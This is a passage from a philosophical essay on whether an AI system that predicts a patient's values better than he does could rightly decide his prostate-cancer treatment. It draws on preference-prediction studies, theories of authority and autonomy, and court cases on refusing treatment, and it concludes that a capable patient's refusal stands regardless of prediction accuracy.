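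Ellis and Huang attribute the instructions' lower score mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Claude wrote more useful instructions from the same 13 choices, and they were on average more than six times as long as the participants' own. Difficulty describing a preference is different from not knowing it, since a man may know quite well how he feels about risk and still write only "go for the safe one unless the other is much better". Participants in Morris and colleagues' study could report their own weights rather well.

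Participants also often misjudged which system would serve them better. Of those for whom one system was more accurate, 56% chose it, which is not reliably better than chance. Most of them (82%) chose a system they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. Those who trusted their written instructions expected the system based on them to do better, but on average the system based on their choices did.

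The main results held when the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, but the two models differed when a person's choices pointed to one lottery and their instructions to the other. When the AI had both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Whether an AI system goes by what people tell it or by what they have done may therefore depend on who built it.

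These results weaken the transfer premise, which Gafni and colleagues defended on the grounds that it is hard for a doctor to learn each patient's preferences. In this experiment, the answers to two well-chosen questions conveyed as much as a paragraph of instructions. A urologist's AI system could ask the man to choose between a few imaginary outcomes, such as a lower risk of the cancer spreading with some urinary leakage, or a higher risk without leakage.

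However, most men have never chosen a cancer treatment, so they have no record of similar choices, and their answers about imaginary outcomes may depend on how the system asks the questions. The gamblers in Las Vegas, for example, ranked bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the old and new questions had the same form, so a system that had learned a quirk of the form would have scored better for it. The participants also made both sets of choices in one session, which lasted 27 minutes on average, whereas a patient's decision has to suit him for years.

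### When examples made no difference

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result when they studied moral choices in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They used data from 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers showed language models 20 of each person's decisions and had them predict the other 20.

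| Predictor | Without examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Average of all eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

On average, the examples didn't help the language models. The examples did contain useful information, since much simpler programs learned a good deal from the same 20 decisions (last two rows).

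All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ellis and Huang used, is more recent than any of them and learned roughly as much from 13 choices as a standard economic model did. But the tasks also differ, and a rule about who deserves a kidney may be harder to learn from examples than an attitude to risk. When the options differ in only a few known ways, a small statistical model may represent someone's values better than a language model does, and the person can inspect some small models, such as decision trees.

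Dickerson and colleagues also examined a version in which people could leave the decision to a coin toss. With examples, the best language model predicted 54.5% of these answers and the small neural network 76.1%. In separate tests, the language models' answers rarely showed indecision, even when the researchers offered it as an option. A value model needs to be able to represent that a patient doesn't yet know what he wants. If it always produces a preference, he may mistake that preference for one he already had.

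### The comparison with people's own forecasts

These studies show that AI can predict many of an individual's answers, sometimes almost as consistently as the individual repeats them. But they compare AI systems with a person's stated answers, with relatives, or with statistical models, not with capable people's own forecasts of what they will later choose, feel or endorse. They therefore don't establish that an AI system knows any competent adult's values better than that adult does. In medicine, it is still unsettled whether AI can predict many of an individual's answers. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that earlier work suggests language models can predict the average patient's choices about 70% of the time, but that it remains unclear whether they can predict how individual patients differ.

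AI is probably most likely to outpredict people on how satisfied they will later be with a choice, because people forecast this poorly. Speed daters in a study by Gilbert and colleagues made better forecasts when they had one stranger's report, so a system with reports from thousands of former patients might well predict how the man will feel about leakage better than he can. But it could do that while knowing almost nothing about him, so an accurate prediction wouldn't show that it understood his values.

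Current models may also share some of people's errors. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' estimates of people's life satisfaction with the satisfaction those people reported in surveys. Unemployment and poor health are associated with lower satisfaction, but the models consistently overestimated how strongly. Healthy people make a similar mistake when they guess what life on dialysis is like. The models estimated only present satisfaction, using survey data, and they are no longer new. But if the error persists, a value model could confirm a patient's exaggerated fears.

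A study comparing people's predictions of their own feelings with a model's wouldn't be hard to design. For a bachelor's thesis, Liepelt had participants report their mood five times a day for 14 days and predict how they would feel a few hours later. The thesis compared these forecasts with those of a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates its estimate with each new reading. People's forecasts became less accurate as the interval grew from three hours to six.

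A version for prostate cancer would take years instead of hours. At diagnosis, several hundred men would write down how much they expected leakage, impotence or an untreated tumor to bother them, and whether they expected to stand by their choice of treatment. A value model would make the same forecasts from an interview with each man, and the researchers would not show him the results. Yearly questionnaires, like those in ProtecT, would then show which forecasts were closer. The researchers would also need a forecast that was the same for everyone who had the same treatment, to separate knowledge of the individual man from knowledge of patients in general. If the value model's forecasts were more accurate than the men's but no more accurate than this common forecast, its advantage would come from information about what the treatments are like to live with, which the men could also learn.

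## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

A study like the one just described might one day show that a value model predicts men's values better than the men themselves do. Suppose it did, and that the same AI system matched any urologist on the medical facts. The man's chance of a right decision is 0.72, or 0.855 if he understands the facts as well as the experts do. If the system had a 0.95 chance of being right about the facts and the same chance of being right about his values, its chance of a right decision would be about 0.90. The third premise of the argument from divided knowledge would then be false, and the best-decider premise would support letting the system decide.

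The man would have good reason to take the system's recommendation seriously, and usually to follow it. It is less clear that he would have a duty to follow it, or that a hospital could give him the recommended treatment after he refused it.

### Mill and Hayek on who knows best

Defenders of free choice have often appealed to what individuals know about themselves. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that about their own feelings and circumstances, even ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else". People who overrule someone in a matter that concerns only him have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit his case. Mill's claim is broader than the third premise because it also covers a person's circumstances, which are facts. The man with prostate cancer may drive a delivery van and spend hours at a time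 far from a toilet, which his urologist won't know unless he mentions it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about whole economies. He thought central planners would fail because nearly everyone has some unique knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Others can use a person's knowledge only if they let him make the decisions that depend on it, or make those decisions with his active cooperation. This is close to the transfer premise. But an AI system that interviews the man for two hours has his active cooperation, and may well learn about the van.

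Mill's complaint about general presumptions applies to a model that knows only what most patients want, as GPT-5.4 did in the life-story study. It applies less to a model built from long interviews. If a system ever closed the gap completely, these two arguments about knowledge would give no reason to leave the decision with the man. (Mill had other reasons, including that people develop their judgment by using it.)

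### An AI that knows better and leaves the choice open

In *Liberal AI* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, reads Mill and Hayek as basing the case for freedom of choice on what choosers know. He proposes AI "Choice Engines" that would correct people's ignorance and biases while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

An earlier paper, *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024), describes how such engines might work. A person gives some information about themselves and what they want, and the engine recommends options, perhaps ranked as good, better and best. A car buyer might overlook that paying $800 more now would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years. The engine could list the more efficient car first, and the buyer could still choose another.

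Sunstein values personalization because measures aimed at everyone often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. An engine that advises men on prostate treatment could correct one man's exaggerated fear of leakage and leave another man's realistic fear alone.

A mildly paternalistic engine might only set a default, a moderately paternalistic one would add warnings and extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one could forbid every option except the one it rated best. Sunstein generally wants to keep the choice open, but in the 2024 paper he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which could give way if people were doing enough harm to their future selves.

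One of Sunstein's main reasons for the presumption is that people care about different things. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) concludes that nudges often improve welfare more than mandates do when choosers vary, and that the welfare case for coercion is stronger when most of them make mistakes. Variety is a strong objection to a single rule for everyone, but a sufficiently accurate engine could remove that objection by giving each person a different mandate. If welfare is all that matters, a more accurate engine leaves less reason to let anyone overrule it.

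*Liberal AI* also appeals to autonomy and dignity, which might justify keeping the choice open even for someone who will choose badly. (Brendan McCord replies in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that people who can always opt out may still lose the ability to judge for themselves.) But anyone who appeals to autonomy needs to explain when autonomy outweighs a better result.

### When following someone else serves your own reasons

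The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of this kind. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Unlike advice, its directives create duties, and people subject to them should set aside at least some of their own reasons for acting differently.

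*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) separates the account into conditions. The table applies them to an AI system that knows both the medicine and the man's values better than he does.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal justification | The man does better by his own reasons if he follows the system's directives than if he doesn't | Yes, by assumption |
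| Dependence | The directives are based on reasons that already apply to him | Yes, if the system works from his aims and ignores, for example, the hospital's profits |
| Knowability | He can reliably tell that the system has authority | Uncertain |
| Independence | In this matter, acting correctly is more important than deciding for himself | Disputed |

Viehoff (2016) explains in *Authority and Expertise* why it matters whether people can identify experts. An expert's directives can make up for a person's poor judgment only if that person is better at recognizing the expert than at making the decision. Suppose good advisory systems are right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which sound just as convincing, are right 50% of the time. A man who is right 72% of the time on his own gains by following a system only if the chance that he has picked a good one is more than 55%.

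How the man could check the system depends on what it is supposed to know. Viehoff points out that people who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker, because they can tell whether the shoes fit. But a person can assess someone else's moral judgment only against his own considered view. If a value model predicts how much the man will enjoy his holidays and purchases, he can find out within a year how often it is right. If it predicts what he would want after long reflection, he can only compare the prediction with his current judgment, which the model is supposed to improve on.

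Viehoff mainly argues against rule by political experts. Citizens with different moral views would recognize different experts, but a state needs most of its citizens to obey the same one. Patients don't need to agree, because each can follow a different adviser. So authority based on expertise is easier to defend over one patient than over a country.

Kirby asks whether the man must also believe that the system meets the conditions. Raz writes that someone who follows an authority keeps their "ultimate self-reliance", because their own judgment led them to recognize it. If so, even an excellent system has no authority over a man who sincerely doubts it. But Raz also defends governments that act on truths about the good life that some citizens reject, which seems to require authority over people who don't believe the government has it. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose between these positions.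 If belief isn't required, the system could have authority over the man even if he thought it had misunderstood him.

### The exception for deciding for oneself

Raz's independence condition rules out authority wherever deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. He thinks people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by taking up projects, commitments and relationships, and they can't do this if someone else decides for them.

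Viehoff gives romantic choices as an example of the difficulty, but largely avoids it by concentrating on moral duties. In one of his cases, someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger how to do it. The passenger ought to do as the doctor says, because the passenger has a duty to try to save a life. The man with prostate cancer may owe his wife a conversation about his treatment, but he doesn't owe anyone the medically best choice, so the argument for obeying the doctor on the plane doesn't apply to him.

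If the system meets the other conditions, the dispute depends only on this exception. In the earlier example, the man's mistakes cause him 1.4 units of regret on average, so even a perfect system could reduce his regret by no more than that. If deciding for himself is worth more than 1.4 units to him, no improvement in the system could give it authority over this decision. Fully explaining the facts to him would roughly halve his regret, so deciding for himself would then have to be worth only about 0.7 units to rule out that authority.

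Nobody can really measure the value of deciding for oneself in units of regret. Most people would give it almost no weight when choosing between two similar antibiotics, and a great deal when choosing whom to marry. Cancer treatment is somewhere in between. One man may see it as a technical problem he wants someone else to solve, while another may think it determines what sort of husband he will be for the next twenty years.

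However, if the weight depends on how much each man cares about deciding, it is one of his values, and the value model could estimate it. A system that knew him well might conclude that it should leave the choice to him, or that he didn't care enough about choosing for that to matter. Raz avoids part of this problem because he thinks autonomy is part of a good life, and that its value doesn't depend only on what a person wants. But on his view autonomy can still be outweighed, and somebody has to judge when. A system that knows better about everything else might know better about this too. The exception therefore protects the man's choice only when his autonomy outweighs the other considerations, and a more secure protection would need a different basis.

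### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007), the political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the *expert/boss fallacy*: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but thinks this leaves open who should be in charge. He writes that even a doctor's right to perform a procedure comes mainly from the patient's consent, which the doctor's expertise makes it sensible to give.

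Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts. If a jury acquits a guilty man, a neighbor who knows the truth still has no right to lock him up. Juries would lose their authority if they were no more accurate than a coin toss, but they don't have to be the most accurate judges available. A patient's decision might be binding in a similar way. He would need the capacity to make it, but he wouldn't have to be better at making it than everyone else.

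The objection shows that the argument has a gap, but the best-decider premise would fill it, and so would Raz's service conception, though with more conditions. Critics think Raz's version repeats the mistake. According to Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and legitimate authority. *The Role of Authority* argues that being able to play an authority's role isn't enough to make someone an authority. This seems right about the man with prostate cancer. He may be foolish to ignore an excellent recommendation, but he doesn't seem to be disobeying anyone.

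Estlund raised the fallacy in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more say over policy. Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". That is a reasonable point about elections, because a law binds everyone and some people will impose it on others whoever decides. But the man can decide on his own treatment without imposing it on anyone. A defender of the AI system would have to show that "because it knows best" is a better answer than "because it's my body", which is much harder.

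Estlund also argues that expertise can't justify political authority if people could reasonably doubt who the experts are. Caplan suspects that this test is circular, and Viehoff mentions critics who doubt that there is a principled way to decide whose doubts count. This part of Estlund's argument may weaken over time if the expert is an AI system. The man can reasonably doubt a system he started using last week, but his doubt would be harder to defend if the system had nearly always predicted his choices and his later satisfaction correctly for ten years. The simpler objection, that being correct doesn't make anyone boss, wouldn't weaken, because it already grants that the expert is correct.

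### What a choice is worth when something else predicts better

We can also ask what the man would lose if the system decided for him. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon distinguishes several reasons people want to have a choice.

| Value of having the choice | Scanlon's example | Effect of a better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | He orders his own meal because he is likely to pick something he will enjoy | Removes it |
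| Demonstrative | He chooses his wife's anniversary present himself because that gives it a special meaning | None |
| Symbolic | He orders for himself so as not to reveal how little he knows about food | None directly |

Choice has *predictive* value when a person's response to the options is a good guide to what will suit them. Scanlon emphasizes that this value depends on the alternatives. In an exotic restaurant, for example, he might get a meal he liked better if his more sophisticated friends ordered for him. An accurate value model would be like having such a friend for every decision. The argument from divided knowledge relies entirely on predictive value, so it gives no reason to let the man decide once the system predicts better than he does.

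*Demonstrative* value comes from what a choice expresses about the person who makes it. Scanlon admits that his wife would probably get a present she liked better if she chose it herself, and that a decorator might furnish his apartment better than he does. He still wants to make these choices himself, and he wants even more strongly to choose where he works and how he lives. His examples already assume that someone else would choose better, so finding a better chooser doesn't weaken them. The man may want surveillance partly to express how much he values the physical side of his marriage. If the system picked surveillance for him, he would get the same treatment, but it would no longer express this in the same way.

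*Symbolic* value depends on what having a choice implies about a person's standing. Where adults normally decide about their own treatment, refusing to let one adult decide suggests that he is less competent than others. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, applies this to medicine and thinks it matters most for people whose competence others already question, such as teenagers and older people with declining memories. If younger patients may go home despite the risks, a hospital that stops an older patient from doing so treats him as less than their equal. But a doctor doesn't demean a patient by refusing to provide a treatment that doesn't work.

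A change in social practice might remove the symbolic value of choosing for oneself, though a better predictor doesn't. Scanlon thinks people have less reason to resent a restriction when the mistake it prevents is so common that the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior. If AI systems chose everybody's cancer treatment, a patient couldn't complain that the hospital had ranked him below others. He could still object that nobody was treating adults as fit to run their own lives, but that complaint doesn't depend on comparing one patient with another.

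Scanlon also describes when restricting people's choices for their own good is likely to seem justified. The mistake would have to be common and very harmful, people's own choices would have to be a poor protection against it, and they would have to lose little opportunity for self-expression. He thinks that loss is trivial in the case of seat belt laws. The case for restricting a man's choice of treatment for low-risk prostate cancer is much weaker, because death rates in ProtecT hardly differed between the options and the side effects concern sex, dignity and marriage. If a system predicted better than the man, that would show that his own choice was a poorer protection than he thought, but it wouldn't change the death rates or the kinds of side effects.

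### Handing the decision over

The man could get most of the benefit of a better decider by asking the system to choose for him. Walker sees nothing demeaning in this kind of delegation, such as when a patient who has had a genuine opportunity to choose leaves the choice to his doctor or his daughter. Delegating to his daughter can also have demonstrative value, since it may show how much he trusts her.

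Raz and Estlund would disagree about what the man's request adds. Estlund thinks consent is the main source of a doctor's right to decide. Raz, as Kirby explains, gives consent only a marginal role. It can make an authority legitimate if the authority already falls just short, but it generally can't justify an otherwise unjustified one. Estlund's view fits this case better, because the man is asking for a service and hasn't promised to obey. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens similarly treats the question of why you should let someone else decide for you as broader than the problem of authority.

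Apparent delegation isn't always valid. Estlund notes that agreement under threat doesn't count as consent, and that nobody can consent without realizing it. So if a clinic's software selects a treatment by default and the patient never objects, he hasn't delegated the decision. Sunstein describes employers who automatically enroll their staff in a retirement plan and let them opt out. This may be good policy, but an employee who never opened the letter about the plan hasn't asked the employer to choose.

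It is hard to say how much a patient must understand before he can hand a decision to someone else. Walker imagines a man who discusses his options with his adult daughter, can't decide, and asks her to choose. She decides against active treatment, though he may never have properly understood the risks. There is nothing wrong with this if choice matters because of what it implies about his standing. If choice matters because people make their lives their own by choosing, his delegation less clearly counts.

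The man with prostate cancer may be delegating to avoid having to master the survival figures, so requiring him to master them first would defeat the purpose. It seems enough for him to know that the decision could leave him impotent or incontinent, who or what will make it and on what basis, and how to take the decision back. He may still delegate unwisely, since Ellis and Huang found that people are bad at telling which AI system will choose better for them. But an unwise delegation can be valid, just as an unwise choice of treatment can.

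Mill considered an extreme version of the question of whether a delegation must be revocable. He argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. Mill thought this reasoning applied more widely, and doubted that any commitment should be completely irrevocable, except perhaps commitments about money. The objection to selling oneself into slavery doesn't apply when the man asks an AI system to choose one treatment, but it would begin to apply if he irrevocably handed over every medical decision for the rest of his life.

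Some people want to be held to an earlier decision, though. The man might know that he panics, and instruct the system to keep him on surveillance for a month even if he begs for surgery. If he can cancel the instruction as soon as he panics, it hardly protects him. A reasonable compromise would be to require a conversation with his urologist and a wait of a few days before the cancellation took effect. An absolute bar would be harder to defend, because he might ask for surgery after a new scan showed that the cancer had grown, and the system might wrongly treat his request as panic. By contrast, he should be able to withdraw from surgery at any time before it starts, because removing the prostate is irreversible.

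Suppose two hospitals use the same system, and it selects surveillance for two men with the same cancer and the same values. The first man asked it to choose, while the second man's hospital let it choose without asking him. If both men do equally well, the best-decider premise can't explain why the second has a complaint. But the first man decided what to hand over and to whom, and he could have taken the decision back. If the system had also started choosing his diet, it would have exceeded his request. The second man had no chance to set such limits, and he can object to that even if he would have chosen surveillance himself.

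Anyone who trusts the system can already follow its advice or ask it to choose for them, which also limits how much good it could do by having authority. Authority would mainly affect people who have heard the recommendation and still want something else, and it could improve their results only by overriding them.

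## The right to make a choice that others think unwise

Someone can understand a recommendation and still turn it down. Suppose the man's prostate cancer has started to advance after three years of surveillance. The AI system recommends surgery, and his urologist agrees. He follows their reasoning, finds no mistake in it, and refuses. By assumption, the system knows both the medicine and his values better than he does. Most people would still say nobody may operate on him, because it is his body.

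People who defend someone's right to make an unwise choice are appealing to *sovereignty*, the right to decide matters within your own domain, whether or not you decide well. If a person has this right, it doesn't depend on their knowing best, so they don't lose it when a system knows better than they do.

### Sovereignty over one's own life

The philosopher Joel Feinberg modeled this right on the sovereignty of nations in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), which later supplied most of a chapter in his book *Harm to Self* (1986). A country keeps the right to govern itself even if its neighbors would govern it better, and Feinberg thought the same was true of people. A person's domain includes their body, privacy and property, and at least the most important decisions about how to live.

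Within that domain the right is all or nothing. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as surely as a squadron of jets over its capital, though less seriously. So nobody may justify a small intrusion by saying that it does more good than harm. Awkwardly, a seat belt law then seems to violate a driver's sovereignty as surely as forced surgery would. Feinberg advised liberals who want to allow such laws to limit the domain to critical decisions, rather than allow any weighing of good against harm within it. The man's refusal of surgery falls within the domain either way.

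The comparison with nations is weakest when a government massacres its own citizens, because other countries may then have a right to intervene. But Feinberg pointed out that citizens are people with rights of their own, while a person's organs and desires are not. He concluded that individuals have a stronger claim to sovereignty than nations do.

Feinberg also distinguished four views of how the right to decide relates to a person's own good. The right-hand column applies each view to an AI system that knows better than a person what is good for them.

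| How the right relates to the person's good | What a better-informed AI system would change |
|---|---|
| People have the right only because choosing for themselves usually serves their good | The right weakens as the system improves |
| Overruling people always does them more harm than it prevents | Nothing, because the system could never help by overruling anyone |
| The right comes first, even when using it is bad for the person | Nothing |
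| The right and the person's good both count, and we have to balance them | The right loses more often |

The argument from divided knowledge belongs in the top row, and Raz's exception for deciding for oneself is close to the bottom one. Feinberg thought Mill mostly held the top view but was tempted by the second. The second view would have let Mill oppose all paternalism while still caring only about results, but he couldn't show that overruling someone does more harm than good in *every* case. Feinberg preferred the third view, on which a person may decide to risk his life, even rashly, because that life "belongs to him and to no one else".

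### When a person's will settles the question

Respecting this right takes more than giving great weight to what a patient wants. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, illustrates this with two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands the operation but refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. Carl lacks capacity, so a surrogate decides for him.

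Suppose neither man gets the tube, in each case because he doesn't want it. Carl's surrogate asked what would be best for Carl and concluded that forcing an operation on him would do more harm than leaving him alone. Carl's wish outweighed every other consideration, but the surrogate still weighed it against them. Groll calls such a wish *substantially decisive*. Bob's refusal is *structurally decisive*. It works like an order that only Bob has the authority to give, and his doctor shouldn't weigh it against what would be good for him. If she told Bob that she had considered his wishes and decided against surgery, he could fairly reply that it wasn't her decision.

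A considerate AI system could treat everybody like Carl, giving so much weight to the distress of being overruled that it never recommended treatment against anyone's will. The man with prostate cancer would then always get his way, but on Groll's account the system would not be respecting his will, because it would defer to him only because it calculated that this was best for him.

This is also how Bob's doctor differs from the robots in the off-switch game, which treat a person's answer only as evidence. If I know that a claim is false, your assurance that it is true gives me no reason to believe it. But Groll argues that an order can give someone a reason to act even when they know that obeying it will do no good. A system that is certain surgery would be best for the man learns nothing from his refusal, but the refusal still gives it a reason not to arrange the operation.

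Sovereignty protects refusals more firmly than requests. For Feinberg, the right to have an operation depends on finding a willing surgeon, and Groll notes that Bob can refuse surgery without necessarily being able to demand it. A urologist may decline to operate for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as her conscience or a shortage of operating time. On one view Groll considers, a patient can insist only that she not refuse purely for his own good.

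### What doctors must disclose

One of the two ways courts have protected patients' choices fits the argument from divided knowledge quite well. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court heard the case of a 19-year-old left partly paralyzed after back surgery. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The judges held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, whatever other doctors usually disclose. They reasoned that patients depend on doctors for medical facts but should decide for themselves where their interests lie.

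The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she thought that serious injury was unlikely and that women who knew would ask for a cesarean, which she didn't think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, and any risk that the doctor should realize this particular patient would care about.

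Both rules make the doctor hand over the facts so that the patient can apply his own values. Both courts also spoke of patients' right to decide, so their reasoning didn't rest only on who knows what. But *Canterbury* protects that right only in part, because to win damages a patient has to show that a *prudent* person in his position would have refused the treatment if told of the risk. A patient who would have refused only for eccentric reasons can't recover damages.

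### Refusals that need no good reason

The law on refusing treatment protects eccentric patients much better. In *Re T*, Donaldson, Butler-Sloss and Staughton (1992) had to decide whether an English hospital could give blood to an unconscious woman who had earlier refused it. Lord Donaldson wrote that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The argument that doctors know the facts and patients know their own values can't explain this rule, because a patient who has no reasons isn't applying any special knowledge of his values.

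The court nevertheless allowed the hospital to give Miss T the blood. She was 20, heavily pregnant, in severe pain from pneumonia and taking an opioid. Her mother was a committed Jehovah's Witness. Miss T had told her father that she didn't belong to that faith herself, but she twice said that she didn't want a transfusion, each time just after being alone with her mother. Staff assured her that she probably wouldn't need blood and that they could use other fluids, and she signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. The judges concluded that her refusal didn't cover the emergency that followed. Donaldson added that there was ample evidence that she had not been fit to make a binding decision, or that her mother's influence had undermined it. These grounds all concern whether she had really made this choice, rather than whether it was a good one.

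Parliament later wrote a similar rule into the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales. Section 1(4) forbids anyone to treat a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. *From Best Interests to Better Interests* notes that the Act doesn't explain this principle further. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Courts presume that adults have capacity, and anyone who claims that a person lacks it must show that this is more likely than not.

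The judge in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (MacDonald, 2015) applied these sections to a woman known as C, who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt. One of her doctors estimated an 85% to 95% chance that her kidneys would recover if she had dialysis in the meantime. Without dialysis she would probably die within days, but she refused it. She had always cared most about her looks, money and what she called a life that "sparkles", and she dreaded being old or poor.

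The hospital asked the court for permission to treat her, by force if necessary. Two psychiatrists thought she lacked capacity, according to *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, a note by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, but MacDonald found, on balance, that she had it. The judgment, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *The “socialite” who rejected life saving treatment* (2015), explains that people who can weigh a piece of information may still choose, because of their values, to give it no weight. C's disregard for her good prognosis therefore didn't prove that she couldn't understand it. She died later that month.

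Lawyers also have to accept some of their clients' unwise choices. In *McCoy v Louisiana* (2018), the US Supreme Court heard the case of Robert McCoy, who was charged with murdering three of his estranged wife's relatives. McCoy insisted that he was innocent and that corrupt police officers had killed them. His lawyer thought the evidence against him was overwhelming, and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping they would spare his life. They sentenced him to death. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The majority held that lawyers may choose how to argue a case, but that clients choose its objectives, which can include maintaining their innocence. A defendant might prefer a tiny chance of acquittal to life in prison, or might be unable to bear admitting that he killed his family.

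That reasoning sounds like the division of labor, with the client supplying the values. But McCoy's choice also rested on a claim about who committed the murders, and his lawyer was probably the better judge of how a jury would receive that claim. The court protected the choice anyway, and it didn't require McCoy to show that he would have done better with the defense he wanted.

### A refusal that conflicts with lifelong values

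C's refusal was at least in character, but Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes one that is not. Mr. R. is 42, married, and has three children. A fall from a horse has paralyzed him from the neck down, and he will need a ventilator for life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier, while imagining this kind of accident, he told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Suppose a value model built from twenty years of his messages and decisions gives the same result. His doctors could override his refusal, accept it, or challenge it.

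The case for overriding Mr. R.'s choice is that the doctors would be imposing his own values on him rather than theirs. Ben-Moshe calls this *internal paternalism* and thinks it easier to justify than giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is false. It is easier still to justify if Mr. R. could come to agree by thinking the matter through, and the doctors do nothing to stop him from doing so. They might, for example, leave the ventilator on while they talk with him. Ben-Moshe adds that the doctors should know him well, or consult people who do, and should keep explaining to others why they believe he could still come round. If he still wants to die after long discussion, they should concede that this may be what he really wants. Even with these limits, Ben-Moshe leaves open whether the risks of the practice outweigh its benefits.

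A value model would help meet the requirement to know him well, but it wouldn't show that his old values are still his. When Mr. R. told his wife that he would always choose life, he was predicting how he would feel about being paralyzed. His despair a few days after the accident may also include a prediction, and either prediction could be wrong. The model can show that the two conflict, but showing which one is mistaken is much harder, because nothing he did before the accident shows how he would choose after it.

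English law wouldn't let Mr. R.'s doctors override him, however well they thought they knew him. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a woman paralyzed from the neck down asked her hospital to switch off her ventilator. The court found that she had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully.

Accepting Mr. R.'s request on the spot would be lawful, but it hardly seems respectful. A doctor who knew what he had told his wife, and who disconnected the ventilator without mentioning it, would be treating his decision as paperwork. Donaldson and Groll both accept that doctors may try to change a patient's mind. Mill thinks that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that the bridge will give way, we may warn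 him but not stop him, since he must judge whether the risk is worth taking. Mr. R.'s doctors have time to warn him, so Mill's argument for pulling someone back without a warning doesn't apply to them.

The doctors could tell him the value model's result, ask what has changed, and offer to introduce him to people who have lived for years with similar injuries. He might say he had forgotten how strongly he used to feel, and withdraw the request. He might say he meant it at the time but had no idea what paralysis was like. Or he might say the model is wrong about him because he was only trying to reassure his wife. The doctors can't know which of these is true without asking him.

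In practice, Ben-Moshe and Feinberg differ mainly over who decides how long to wait. Both would want the doctors to talk with Mr. R., and both would eventually let him die if he kept asking. Ben-Moshe's argument allows the doctors to impose a delay, whereas Feinberg's view allows them only to ask for one. A short delay to assess his capacity is easy to defend, because disconnecting the ventilator is irreversible. A delay of several months is harder to defend, because the doctors would be treating a capable man all that time after he had refused.

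### Whether the conflict is evidence about capacity

*The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) describes competence as the condition for exercising autonomy rights, so whoever decides that a patient lacks it also removes his protection against being overruled. He would lose that protection if going against everything he has ever cared about were taken to show that he lacks capacity. On that view, doctors who overruled him wouldn't be overriding a sovereign choice.

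MacDonald quotes an earlier judge's warning against letting "the tail of welfare" wag "the dog of capacity", which would mean deciding that a patient lacks capacity because he chose badly. An AI system could bring this mistake back in a subtler form. Mr. R.'s doctors could say that he must lack capacity because he didn't choose what the model predicted.

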